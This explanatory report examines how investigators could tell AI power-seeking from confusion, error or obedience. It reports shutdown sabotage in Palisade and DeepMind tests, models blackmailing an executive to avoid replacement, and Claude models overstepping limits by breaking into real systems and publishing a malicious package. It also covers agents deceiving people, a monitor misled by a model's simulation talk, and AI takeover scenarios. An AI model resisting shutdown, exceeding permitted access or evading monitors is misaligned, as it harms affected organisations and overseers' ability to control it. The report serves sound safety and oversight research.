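Rivals are a better safeguard in principle, since they have the skill to investigate and a reason to. In Kastner's story they suspect the CEO and test his model, but the model is capable enough to fool them. Officials then dismiss the rivals' suspicions, though correct, because the rivals are obviously envious. Subpostmasters who blamed Horizon had a similar problem, because they sounded like thieves making excuses. The outcome depends heavily on the company's lead. If other companies stayed close behind, their tests would be harder to fool, and the AI Futures Project accepts that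 a takeover would be harder.

Leaks are less likely when AI does most of the work, because there are fewer conspirators. The employees who grant access in the story think they are helping to catch spies, so they don't know there is anything to leak. They could still recall the request if asked, which makes them useful witnesses. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing their own goals.

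The capability objection applies here too, since a system that could fool every auditor might also seem able to take power by force. Kastner's first draft had a military coup, but he dropped it because he thought a system able to defeat an army could probably get the same result less crudely.

### Whose takeover it would be

The AI Futures Project notes that a CEO using a loyal AI and an AI exploiting a CEO would look "basically identical from the outside". People disagree about how much the difference matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar says she considers only human rulers to keep her analysis simple, and largely agrees with colleagues who find the distinction between human and AI rulers arbitrary. It may well be arbitrary for citizens who have lost their influence, but it matters to anyone trying to reverse the takeover, because arresting a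 CEO whom an AI was exploiting would leave that AI in place.

One way to draw the line is to ask whose change of mind would change the outcome.

| Situation | If the leader had a change of mind | If the AI's aim changed |
|---|---|---|
| The leader uses AI as one tool among many | The attempt would stop | The leader would use another tool |
| The leader depends on a loyal AI | The attempt would stop | The attempt would fail or serve the new aim |
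| The AI uses the leader as a front | The AI would work around the leader or find another | The attempt would stop |

The first row describes a human takeover and the last an AI takeover. The middle row is harder to classify because it is a human takeover only as long as the AI stays loyal. The leader might have no way to check whether the AI is loyal, and could lose everything if it isn't.

Investigators would find the test hard to apply. An AI using a leader as a front would obey nearly all of the leader's orders, because obedience keeps the front useful. Investigators would learn something only from orders that would reduce the AI's power, such as an order to hand its computers to a rival or to let outside engineers retrain it. A leader who relies on the AI for advice may never think of giving such an order. The answer can also change over time. An AI that obeys after a coup has given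 some evidence of loyalty, but that evidence is much weaker if the AI still needs a human to deal with foreign governments.

The test also identifies influence rather than intent. In the 55–45 vote, no single member's change of mind would have altered the result, but a change in the system's slant would have. The test would give the same result for a lobbyist who had won over six members, or for a system that had no aim and slanted its drafts because of a flaw in its training.

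Hadshar raises a related problem, which is that people may not notice a takeover in time. Asked why rich and influential people wouldn't resist losing their power, she doubted that they would easily tell normal corruption and collusion from "something different where I might now lose power forever". She pictures a country that still holds elections, but where parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Voters pick whoever promises the best state handouts, and a few oligarchs decide everything else.

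Here too, it could help to ask whether it matters when voters change their minds. After an ordinary bribery scandal, they can remove the minister, and a court can cancel the contract. In the scenario Hadshar describes, voters can replace the government, but the important decisions stay the same. One disappointing election would prove little, because voters in healthy democracies often change the government and get much the same policies, sometimes only because another institution has a veto. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, but they would take years to accumulate. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that any arrangement will last forever.

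### AI accounts that passed as people

The best-known field evidence on whether people notice AI in a public debate comes from an experiment done without its subjects' consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 replies to each post and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the reply before an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. For some posts, the models also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

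| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with guesses about the poster | 18% |
| AI, without them | 17% |
| AI trained on past successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The gap between AI and human comments is large, but the comparison favours the AI. The team compared the best of 16 AI drafts with the comments human users wrote, and it left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That rate may be too low, since the comment total could include follow-up replies. Tailoring comments to guesses about the posters made no clear difference, which fits the mixed evidence on personalisation.

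The experiment is more informative about concealment. According to the researchers, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, which was necessarily invented. The accounts posed as trauma counsellors, among other things. Reddit told 404 Media that it had not known about the experiment. The moderators learned of it when the researchers told them on 17 March 2025, and they informed users in April. If the researchers had not disclosed the experiment, users might still believe that the accounts belonged to a few dozen people.

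In this case, people secretly directed the AI and approved every comment. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written arguments can pass as human where nobody is checking, but it doesn't show whether an AI would start such a campaign itself. It also made false alarms more likely. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum's users would now trust that they were not arguing with bots.

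In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect something larger, which they call a swarm. They define it, as quoted by ScienceBlog, as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message, whereas a swarm could supply dozens of different voices that seem to reach the same view independently. The paper warns about swarms but does not measure their effects, and in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst describe them as something they foresee.

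*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds a category in which the agents revise their intermediate objectives as they go, which makes attribution harder. A campaign manager might order a swarm to win support for one candidate, and the agents might decide that this requires discrediting a judge. The manager started the campaign but never chose that target. Asking whose change of mind would have spared the judge could then give two answers, because either the manager or the agents might have called off the attack.

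The Max Planck Society reports a proposal to detect swarms by looking for agreement that would be statistically unlikely among independent people. This should help against crude campaigns, but real movements also produce unlikely agreement. Their members read the same posts, copy one another's slogans and write to the same company in the same week.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

A movement of this kind formed around an AI model in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

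The campaign kept GPT-4o in use for about six more months. There is no sign that the model planned this, though a power-seeking system might well have aimed for it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on which answers people preferred, and people often prefer warm and agreeable ones. In April 2025 the company reversed an update because it made the model too flattering. Users who grew attached to the model defended it for their own reasons. If companies regularly keep the models that inspire loyalty and retire the others, later models may become harder to withdraw without any of them aiming for that, as in emergent disempowerment.

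The campaign would have ended if the users had changed their minds. The model is not known to have had any aim in the campaign, but its manner clearly mattered, since a colder model would probably have had fewer defenders.

A model that was trying to stay in use would also be warm to its users, so its warmth doesn't show whether it had that aim. Investigators could learn more from its conversations by checking whether it brought up its own retirement unprompted, urged people to complain, or gave the same slogans to users who had no contact with one another. They would have to set aside conversations in which users asked for help with a protest letter, because any helpful model would have written one. Even if the model did encourage the campaign, many people who joined it still had a genuine complaint, because OpenAI had taken away something they valued and, in many cases, paid for.

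## Telling power-seeking from confusion, error or obedience

Suppose investigators of the hypothetical cloud outage find a log showing that an AI agent changed the configuration file. They now know which system acted but not why, because the agent would leave the same entry whether it wanted to draw customers to the capacity it manages or had misread an instruction.

Unlike detectives with a human suspect, investigators who have the model and a full record of its inputs can put it back in the same situation as many times as they like, changing one detail to see what it does.

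### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What investigators could change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | State which instruction takes priority | The agent stops |
| Belief that it was in a test | Show the agent that the systems are real | The agent stops |
| Narrow pursuit of a score | Let it succeed honestly, or give up without penalty | The agent stops |
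| Random error | Nothing, but run the same situation again | The agent usually does something else |
| A user's order | Remove the order | The agent stops |
| Power-seeking | Remove what the agent would gain, and leave the task alone | The agent loses interest in the action |

Power-seeking can overlap with confusion, error or obedience. An agent trying to raise its score may collect passwords because they help, and that is power-seeking even though the goal is trivial. Investigators would then want to know whether the agent takes only the access this task needs or would take access on almost any task.

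The tests are also better at ruling out ambiguity than at ruling out power-seeking. If an agent carries on after a clear order to stop, ambiguity is a poor explanation. If it stops, it may have been confused, or it may have been seeking power and judged that disobeying was too risky. Removing the user's order also wouldn't expose a secret loyalty, because training would have put the loyalty in the model's weights.

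### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow a shutdown, which looked like a wish to survive.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported the results in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team noticed that the model's two orders conflicted, because it could not finish the problems if it allowed the shutdown.

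| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

*Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 runs per condition.*

The 7% is less serious than it sounds, because the team counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers first. The clearest instructions produced no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate under them is very probably below 0.3%. They also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 89% of the failures that remained after the advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the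 puzzle. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game.

This is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in this test. It is much weaker evidence that models have no preference for staying on, because a clear order could override a mild preference, and the DeepMind team accepts this.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. The changes reduced resistance in most models, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, but xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs, up from 93%. The DeepMind team, which did not test Grok 4, found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own, so wording probably explains some of the disagreement. A one-week replication described in BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* leaves open whether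 more pressure could bring the resistance back without making the instructions ambiguous again.

Other experiments fit the ambiguity explanation less well. Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Most still blackmailed the executive when the replacement was the only conflict of goals left, and explicit warnings did not reliably stop them, as *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others made poor arguments that replacing them must be bad for the company.

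In a later experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. It did so in 99.7% of trials. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming in their own tests almost disappeared when the prompts lacked that emphasis. The 99.7% rate rules out random error, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted to protect its colleague or was playing the loyal colleague that the scenario seemed to call for.

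Readers also disputed the DeepMind analysis. One argued that a model that resists shutdown because it can't otherwise finish its maths problems is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence. One of the investigators replied that this was a narrow version, tied to one task, and was more afraid of models with long-term goals of their own. They differed mainly over how far instructions can control a model. If a rule such as "shutdown comes first" reliably overrides the task, the narrow version is manageable. The reader expected developers to need a separate rule for every harmful action that happens to be useful, and doubted that a general order to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The investigator shared that doubt, because the model could not tell what the user intended.

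### Four incidents involving Claude models

The shutdown tests were artificial. Better evidence comes from four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model's task was a security exercise: break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

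Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of these cases in July. The company judged them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, largely because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. It also added the fourth case.

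The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which needed an email account to publish software and a phone number to open the account. It couldn't find cryptocurrency to buy a number, so it used a free email service instead and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. Anthropic reran both incidents from points in their records, changing one thing at a time.

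| Model | Change | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | It left the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were allowed | It stopped in 90%, instead of none |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It accessed the company's system in 67%, instead of 69% |
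| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct order not to access it | None |

Ambiguous instructions explain the Opus 4.7 case fairly well. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and nobody had told it which systems were allowed. It changed its behaviour in response to evidence about what was permitted, but not evidence about whether the company was real.

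Belief that it was in a simulation is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. When reruns included extra signs that its target was real, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted as before. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to other copies of the model, they classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The flat statement stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. It seems to have been set on finishing the exercise and to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

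The reminder about allowed systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An investigator who tried only the earlier reminder might have concluded that the model was defying its instructions.

The third case shows how misleading a single run can be. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It was often willing to give up once Anthropic added a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty. It used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In reruns from a later point, when it was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns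 in 40% of attempts.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command for ending the exercise did not work. It tried to quit seven more times, and also broke into another organisation's machine and collected passwords. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would be unlikely to try to quit so often.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises and no attempts to hide evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), written before the fourth case came to light, also concluded that the models were focused on their tasks, but it classed their actions as unauthorised acquisition of resources. Both descriptions fit, because the models engaged in partial power-seeking with the further goal of passing a test. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging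 Face were mainly trying to find out how a scorer worked.

Anthropic also has some experimental evidence that training on flawed scoring can lead to such behaviour. It tested Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried it out in 38% of runs.

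The assessment is limited because Anthropic was judging its own models, used AI models to classify most of the results, and started its reruns partway through, after the models had begun to misbehave. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, compared with about half when the reasoning was removed, because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that nothing was wrong.

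### Anecdotes and matched controls

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned against trusting striking stories about AI. Their 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, people took it as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim had mostly signed at random until he got what he wanted.

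Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. Summerfield and colleagues also note that many studies lack a control condition, so nobody can tell how often the behaviour would occur without the supposed motive. For shutdown tests, they suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence that it wants to survive.

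They did not argue that scheming is impossible, and their objection to contrived stories is weaker after the events of 2026. In August, their own institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its security tests. In the worst case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, though nobody had prompted it to deceive anyone. Their warning about reading beliefs into a model's words has held up better, since Anthropic made that mistake in July.

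The controls they asked for now exist for many real incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, describe ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the reported cause. One such incident occurred in July 2025, when the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, running the program's tests erases the live database because the tests use it, while in the control they use a temporary one. Current models erased the live data in about half of the runs of the rebuilt version and in none of the control runs.

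The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. The reported harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of controls. The team counts 89% of the replications as successful, which is generous. The five models reproduced 57 of the 108, older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and 16 more worked after the team changed details or allowed more time.

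Most reports don't name the model involved, so these reruns usually test a different one. A successful rerun shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm in the models tested, but not that it did so in the original incident, where a different model may have acted for a different reason. However, differences between the five models tested explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between incidents explained 75%.

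A failed rerun is even weaker evidence. A rerun might have helped settle the dispute over whether Amazon's agent Kiro or its permissions caused the 2025 outage, but ROGUE-AI failed to reproduce the cloud version of that deletion. The public reports left out the conversation and tool outputs that came before the deletion, so the team had to guess them.

ROGUE-AI was also not designed to detect power-seeking, because its controls remove a hazard rather than something the agent could gain. Its replication of the Hugging Face incident comes closest to testing for it. The team ran 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed, and listed a shared message board in their configuration. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the configuration listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. The replication reproduces how the agents in the incident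 began to cooperate but not how they escaped, and it doesn't show whether the agents it tested wanted anything beyond the key.

### Consistent aims and random failures

If an agent did something harmful once in a hundred identical runs, a stable goal would be a strange explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They split a model's error into two parts:

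error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should pay a supplier £100. If it pays £130 every time, all of its error is bias, and incoherence is 0. If it pays £130 half the time and £70 the other half, the average is right, all of the error is variance, and incoherence is 1. The squared error is 900 in both cases, but only the first agent could be serving a stable goal of enriching the supplier, though it might just be using the wrong price.

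Researchers tested several models from 2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their failures varied. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as consistent or less so, although that trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

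The later incidents are a reason to doubt the earlier result. Wang and colleagues had the same model repeat the harmful step from each of 208 harmful runs. Only 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated. More often, the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the danger. These findings don't directly contradict the earlier result, because most of the runs were short and the team repeated only one step of each. But Mythos 5 worked for well over 1,000 actions to publish its package, which is hard to describe as incoherent. One long run can't refute a trend, but it shows that long tasks don't always make an agent lose its aim.

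Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where the score matched what people wanted. They worry that when the two differ, consistent pursuit of the wrong target could dominate as models improve. The two differed for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which had impossible tasks.

Inconsistency is also a poor reason to rule out power-seeking, because different actions can all increase an agent's access. An agent might steal a password in one run, open an account in another and ask a colleague for access in a third. An investigator who compared these actions would find them erratic, but the agent would have ended every run with more access. It is therefore worth measuring what the agent gained as well as what it did.

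### Whom people blame

Even if investigators find the right explanation, the public and the courts may divide the blame differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an invented case in which a user asks an AI system for money and the system hacks bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

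| What the AI decided | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method, in order to gain influence | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the user for what the user ordered and the AI for methods it chose itself. But they judged the AI almost the same whether it was using criminal means to carry out a harmless request or seeking power for itself. Public blame is therefore a poor guide to which of the two an AI was doing. When the experimenters swapped the AI and the human in the story, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause. Adding the developer to the story reduced the role they assigned to the user but not the AI's.

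Participants were told exactly what each party had done, so the experiments measure how people judge known facts, not whether they would discover them. The results do suggest that a user who had ordered the hacking might claim to have asked only for money, because people would then judge them less harshly.

### Gaining power without a lasting wish for it

A system can gain power even if investigators correctly find that it has no lasting wish for it. In the shutdown dispute, the reader who defended instrumental convergence pointed out that a model could start every task with a different goal and conclude each time that more access would help. The behaviour would recur even though no goal carried over from one task to the next.

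What the agents gain can also remain after they finish. For example, an account that one agent opened still works, and another agent may find it. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found users with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise it was doing). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a month and that one task in 1,000 leaves behind an unapproved account or password, adding ten a month. If staff find and remove a fifth of the total each month, it levels off at about 50, where removals equal additions. If they remove only a twentieth, it levels off at about 200. No agent seeks more than its task requires, so an investigator who examined any one of them would find an ordinary shortcut. The amount of access that later agents can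 pick up depends on how often agents take shortcuts and how quickly staff remove the leftover accounts and passwords.

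## What reliable detection would require

Anthropic could rerun its models' break-ins because it had full records, which the ROGUE-AI team lacked for Kiro's deletion. What investigators could learn depended heavily on what somebody had recorded beforehand. Besides full records, investigators need to know whose agent acted, how agents normally behave and whether other organisations have seen the same thing. They also need the freedom to publish what they find.

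### Records of what agents did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a crew's mistake back to supervision and company practice. The paper sorts the causes of incidents involving AI agents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how a developer built the agent and stay the same across tasks. They include the training data, the feedback that shaped the model, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors vary by task and include a vague request, a password with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify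 observable mistakes and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

In the invented cloud outage, an agent might have changed the configuration file because its training rewarded it for keeping its capacity full, because a customer's message contained hidden instructions, or because it mistook one file for another. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and more than one may be true. The list of system factors includes training that accidentally rewards power-seeking, so an investigator who worked through the list would consider that cause alongside the ordinary ones.

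Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why records are needed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal its user's private data. Public accounts don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish these instructions from its user's requests, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's inputs, outputs and written reasoning to tell which fault occurred.

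| Kind of record | What a company would keep | What it could settle in the invented outage |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Every prompt, web page, piece of reasoning, action and result, with times and identifiers | Whether the agent misread an instruction |
| System documents | The exact model version, its training methods and a log of changes | Whether the behaviour began after an update |
| Tool records | How the agent got access, what it tried, and the tool's state before and after | Whether somebody gave the agent access to the file or it found its own way in |

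*Adapted from the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues.*

An incident report would contain only redacted logs, the model version and basic facts about the tools. Companies would keep the rest and show it to investigators on request, so how long they keep it matters. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing.

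When OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, the earliest known note between agents was already ten weeks old. A 30-day limit on internal records would have erased it. The licensing agency's drift took two years, so even a year of records would miss the beginning. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

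Good records reduce both missed detections and false alarms. A log might show whether an agent changed a file that everyone thought an engineer had changed. But if an agent can alter its own records, a clean log is weak evidence that it did nothing. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators even when nobody has tampered with it, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

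Storing text is fairly cheap, but reading it can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation involved $400,000 worth of AI access. The loss of privacy may be a bigger problem, since complete logs contain whatever users told the agent and whatever it read in their email. Companies already hold many of these records, but when Ezell and colleagues wrote, keeping full logs was mostly voluntary and no secure system existed for sharing them between organisations.

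### A link from each action to a model and a principal

A log may show only which password was used to change a file. If an engineer and three AI agents share that password, investigators can't tell from the log which of them made the change. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers as a partial solution.

An agent identifier is a label that an AI agent presents when it acts. At its simplest, it identifies a website visitor as an AI agent. A more useful one would identify the running copy, the model version and the company that deployed it, which could then look up whoever the agent was acting for. The company could sign the label digitally with a secret key, so that anyone could check it but nobody without the key could forge it. When one agent passes work to another, the second would also need to carry a record of who started the job.

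Agent identifiers would help most when agents act openly. A cloud provider, a parts supplier and a licensing agency could compare identifiers to learn whether they had dealt with one agent or with three that shared only their weights. This could keep investigators from mistaking unrelated agents for a coordinated plot, or from missing that a single agent was behind all three dealings.

An agent that breaks in with a stolen password has no reason to show its label. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to link their investigations through matching credentials and other traces. A missing label could still be strong evidence of unauthorised activity, but only if authorised agents nearly always carry one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of unauthorised agents show no label. If 5% of authorised agents also lack one, a missing label has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of unauthorised activity.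 If half of authorised agents lack one, the ratio is only 1.6.

A valid label can mislead too, because it doesn't identify who is directing the agent. An outsider who hijacked an agent would act under that agent's label. A company that ordered a break-in could claim that its agent had acted alone, unless a record of the order survived somewhere the company couldn't delete it.

Websites and other services would have to pay for systems to check the labels, and people who run downloaded models could leave the labels off. A permanent label would also let businesses track one person's agent from site to site. Deployers could avoid this by using a different random label for each site and revealing which labels belong to the same agent only to an authorised investigator. Some agents already sign their web requests, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, but no single scheme covers agents in general.

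### A baseline of normal behaviour

Even a complete record of what a known agent did may not show whether anything unusual happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone can't show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had a benign reason for it. It adds that researchers who looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. To judge an action, investigators need to know how often agents do the same thing for ordinary reasons.

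METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides part of this for agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR compared incidents on two scales, according to its *Progress Report* (2026): how far the agent knowingly exceeded what its user allowed, and what it did to avoid detection. Agents with hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

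This is a reason to start with the task when explaining an agent's misconduct, and the motives investigators later found in the Hugging Face case fit it. But it isn't a base rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the 44 incidents came from. The rate would be one in 1,000 if the agents had carried out 44,000 tasks, or one in a million if they had carried out 44 million. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a count with the same problem. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A rival with a lower count might have safer agents, fewer tests or worse monitoring.

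An organisation can build its own baseline by leaving some of the work to people. Officials at the invented licensing agency already decide 100 of its 1,000 monthly applications without the AI system. If the agency chose those 100 at random, a change in the applicants or a manager's request for more caution should affect both groups. By the second year, officials working alone would still approve about 70% of applications, but the approval rate would be only about 65% when the system wrote the drafts. Chance could easily produce that gap in a single month, but would produce it over a whole year only about once in 1,000 times.

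The comparison takes some of the officials' time, raises few new privacy problems and doesn't require access to the model. It would fail if someone gave the officials the easiest applications, or if they had picked up the system's standards from reading its drafts. It also wouldn't reveal a motive, but investigators could use an unusual result to decide where to look, as with statistical screens for cartels.

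### Comparing incidents across organisations

Suppose an agent leaves an unapproved account at each of ten companies. Each company finds one odd account, deletes it and reasonably blames a careless employee. Only someone who saw all ten reports would see the pattern.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues note that these collections usually record where an incident happened and what kind of harm it did, but not the agent's logs. The companies have the logs but don't combine them. Broad categories can also hide a cause. In one example, the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Filing both as collisions would make two separate problems look like one.

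Sharing reports mainly reduces missed detections, but it can add false alarms, because some reports will match by coincidence or because the companies use the same faulty software. Companies also have reasons not to share reports, since a detailed one might expose customers' data, give rivals useful information or help someone sue.

### Warning levels and slow change

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology propose summarising such reports with a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. They distinguish indicators, behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, documented cases of those behaviours.

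Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and model and behaviour drift. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but goes wrong in a new situation. In one experiment, a game-playing program trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to go right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Drift means a model gradually loses its good behaviour as developers update it or users reward the wrong things.

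The scale has a baseline and five warning levels.

| Level | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0: baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1: low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3: high | Consistent incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
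| 4: severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5: emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place on the scale, which appeared five months earlier. The agents came from a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company, acquired resources without permission and falsified some records, which suggests level 3 or 4. The scale doesn't make clear whether one severe case is enough for level 4 or whether incidents must also be widespread, so two careful officials could agree on all the facts and still issue different warnings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level in February.

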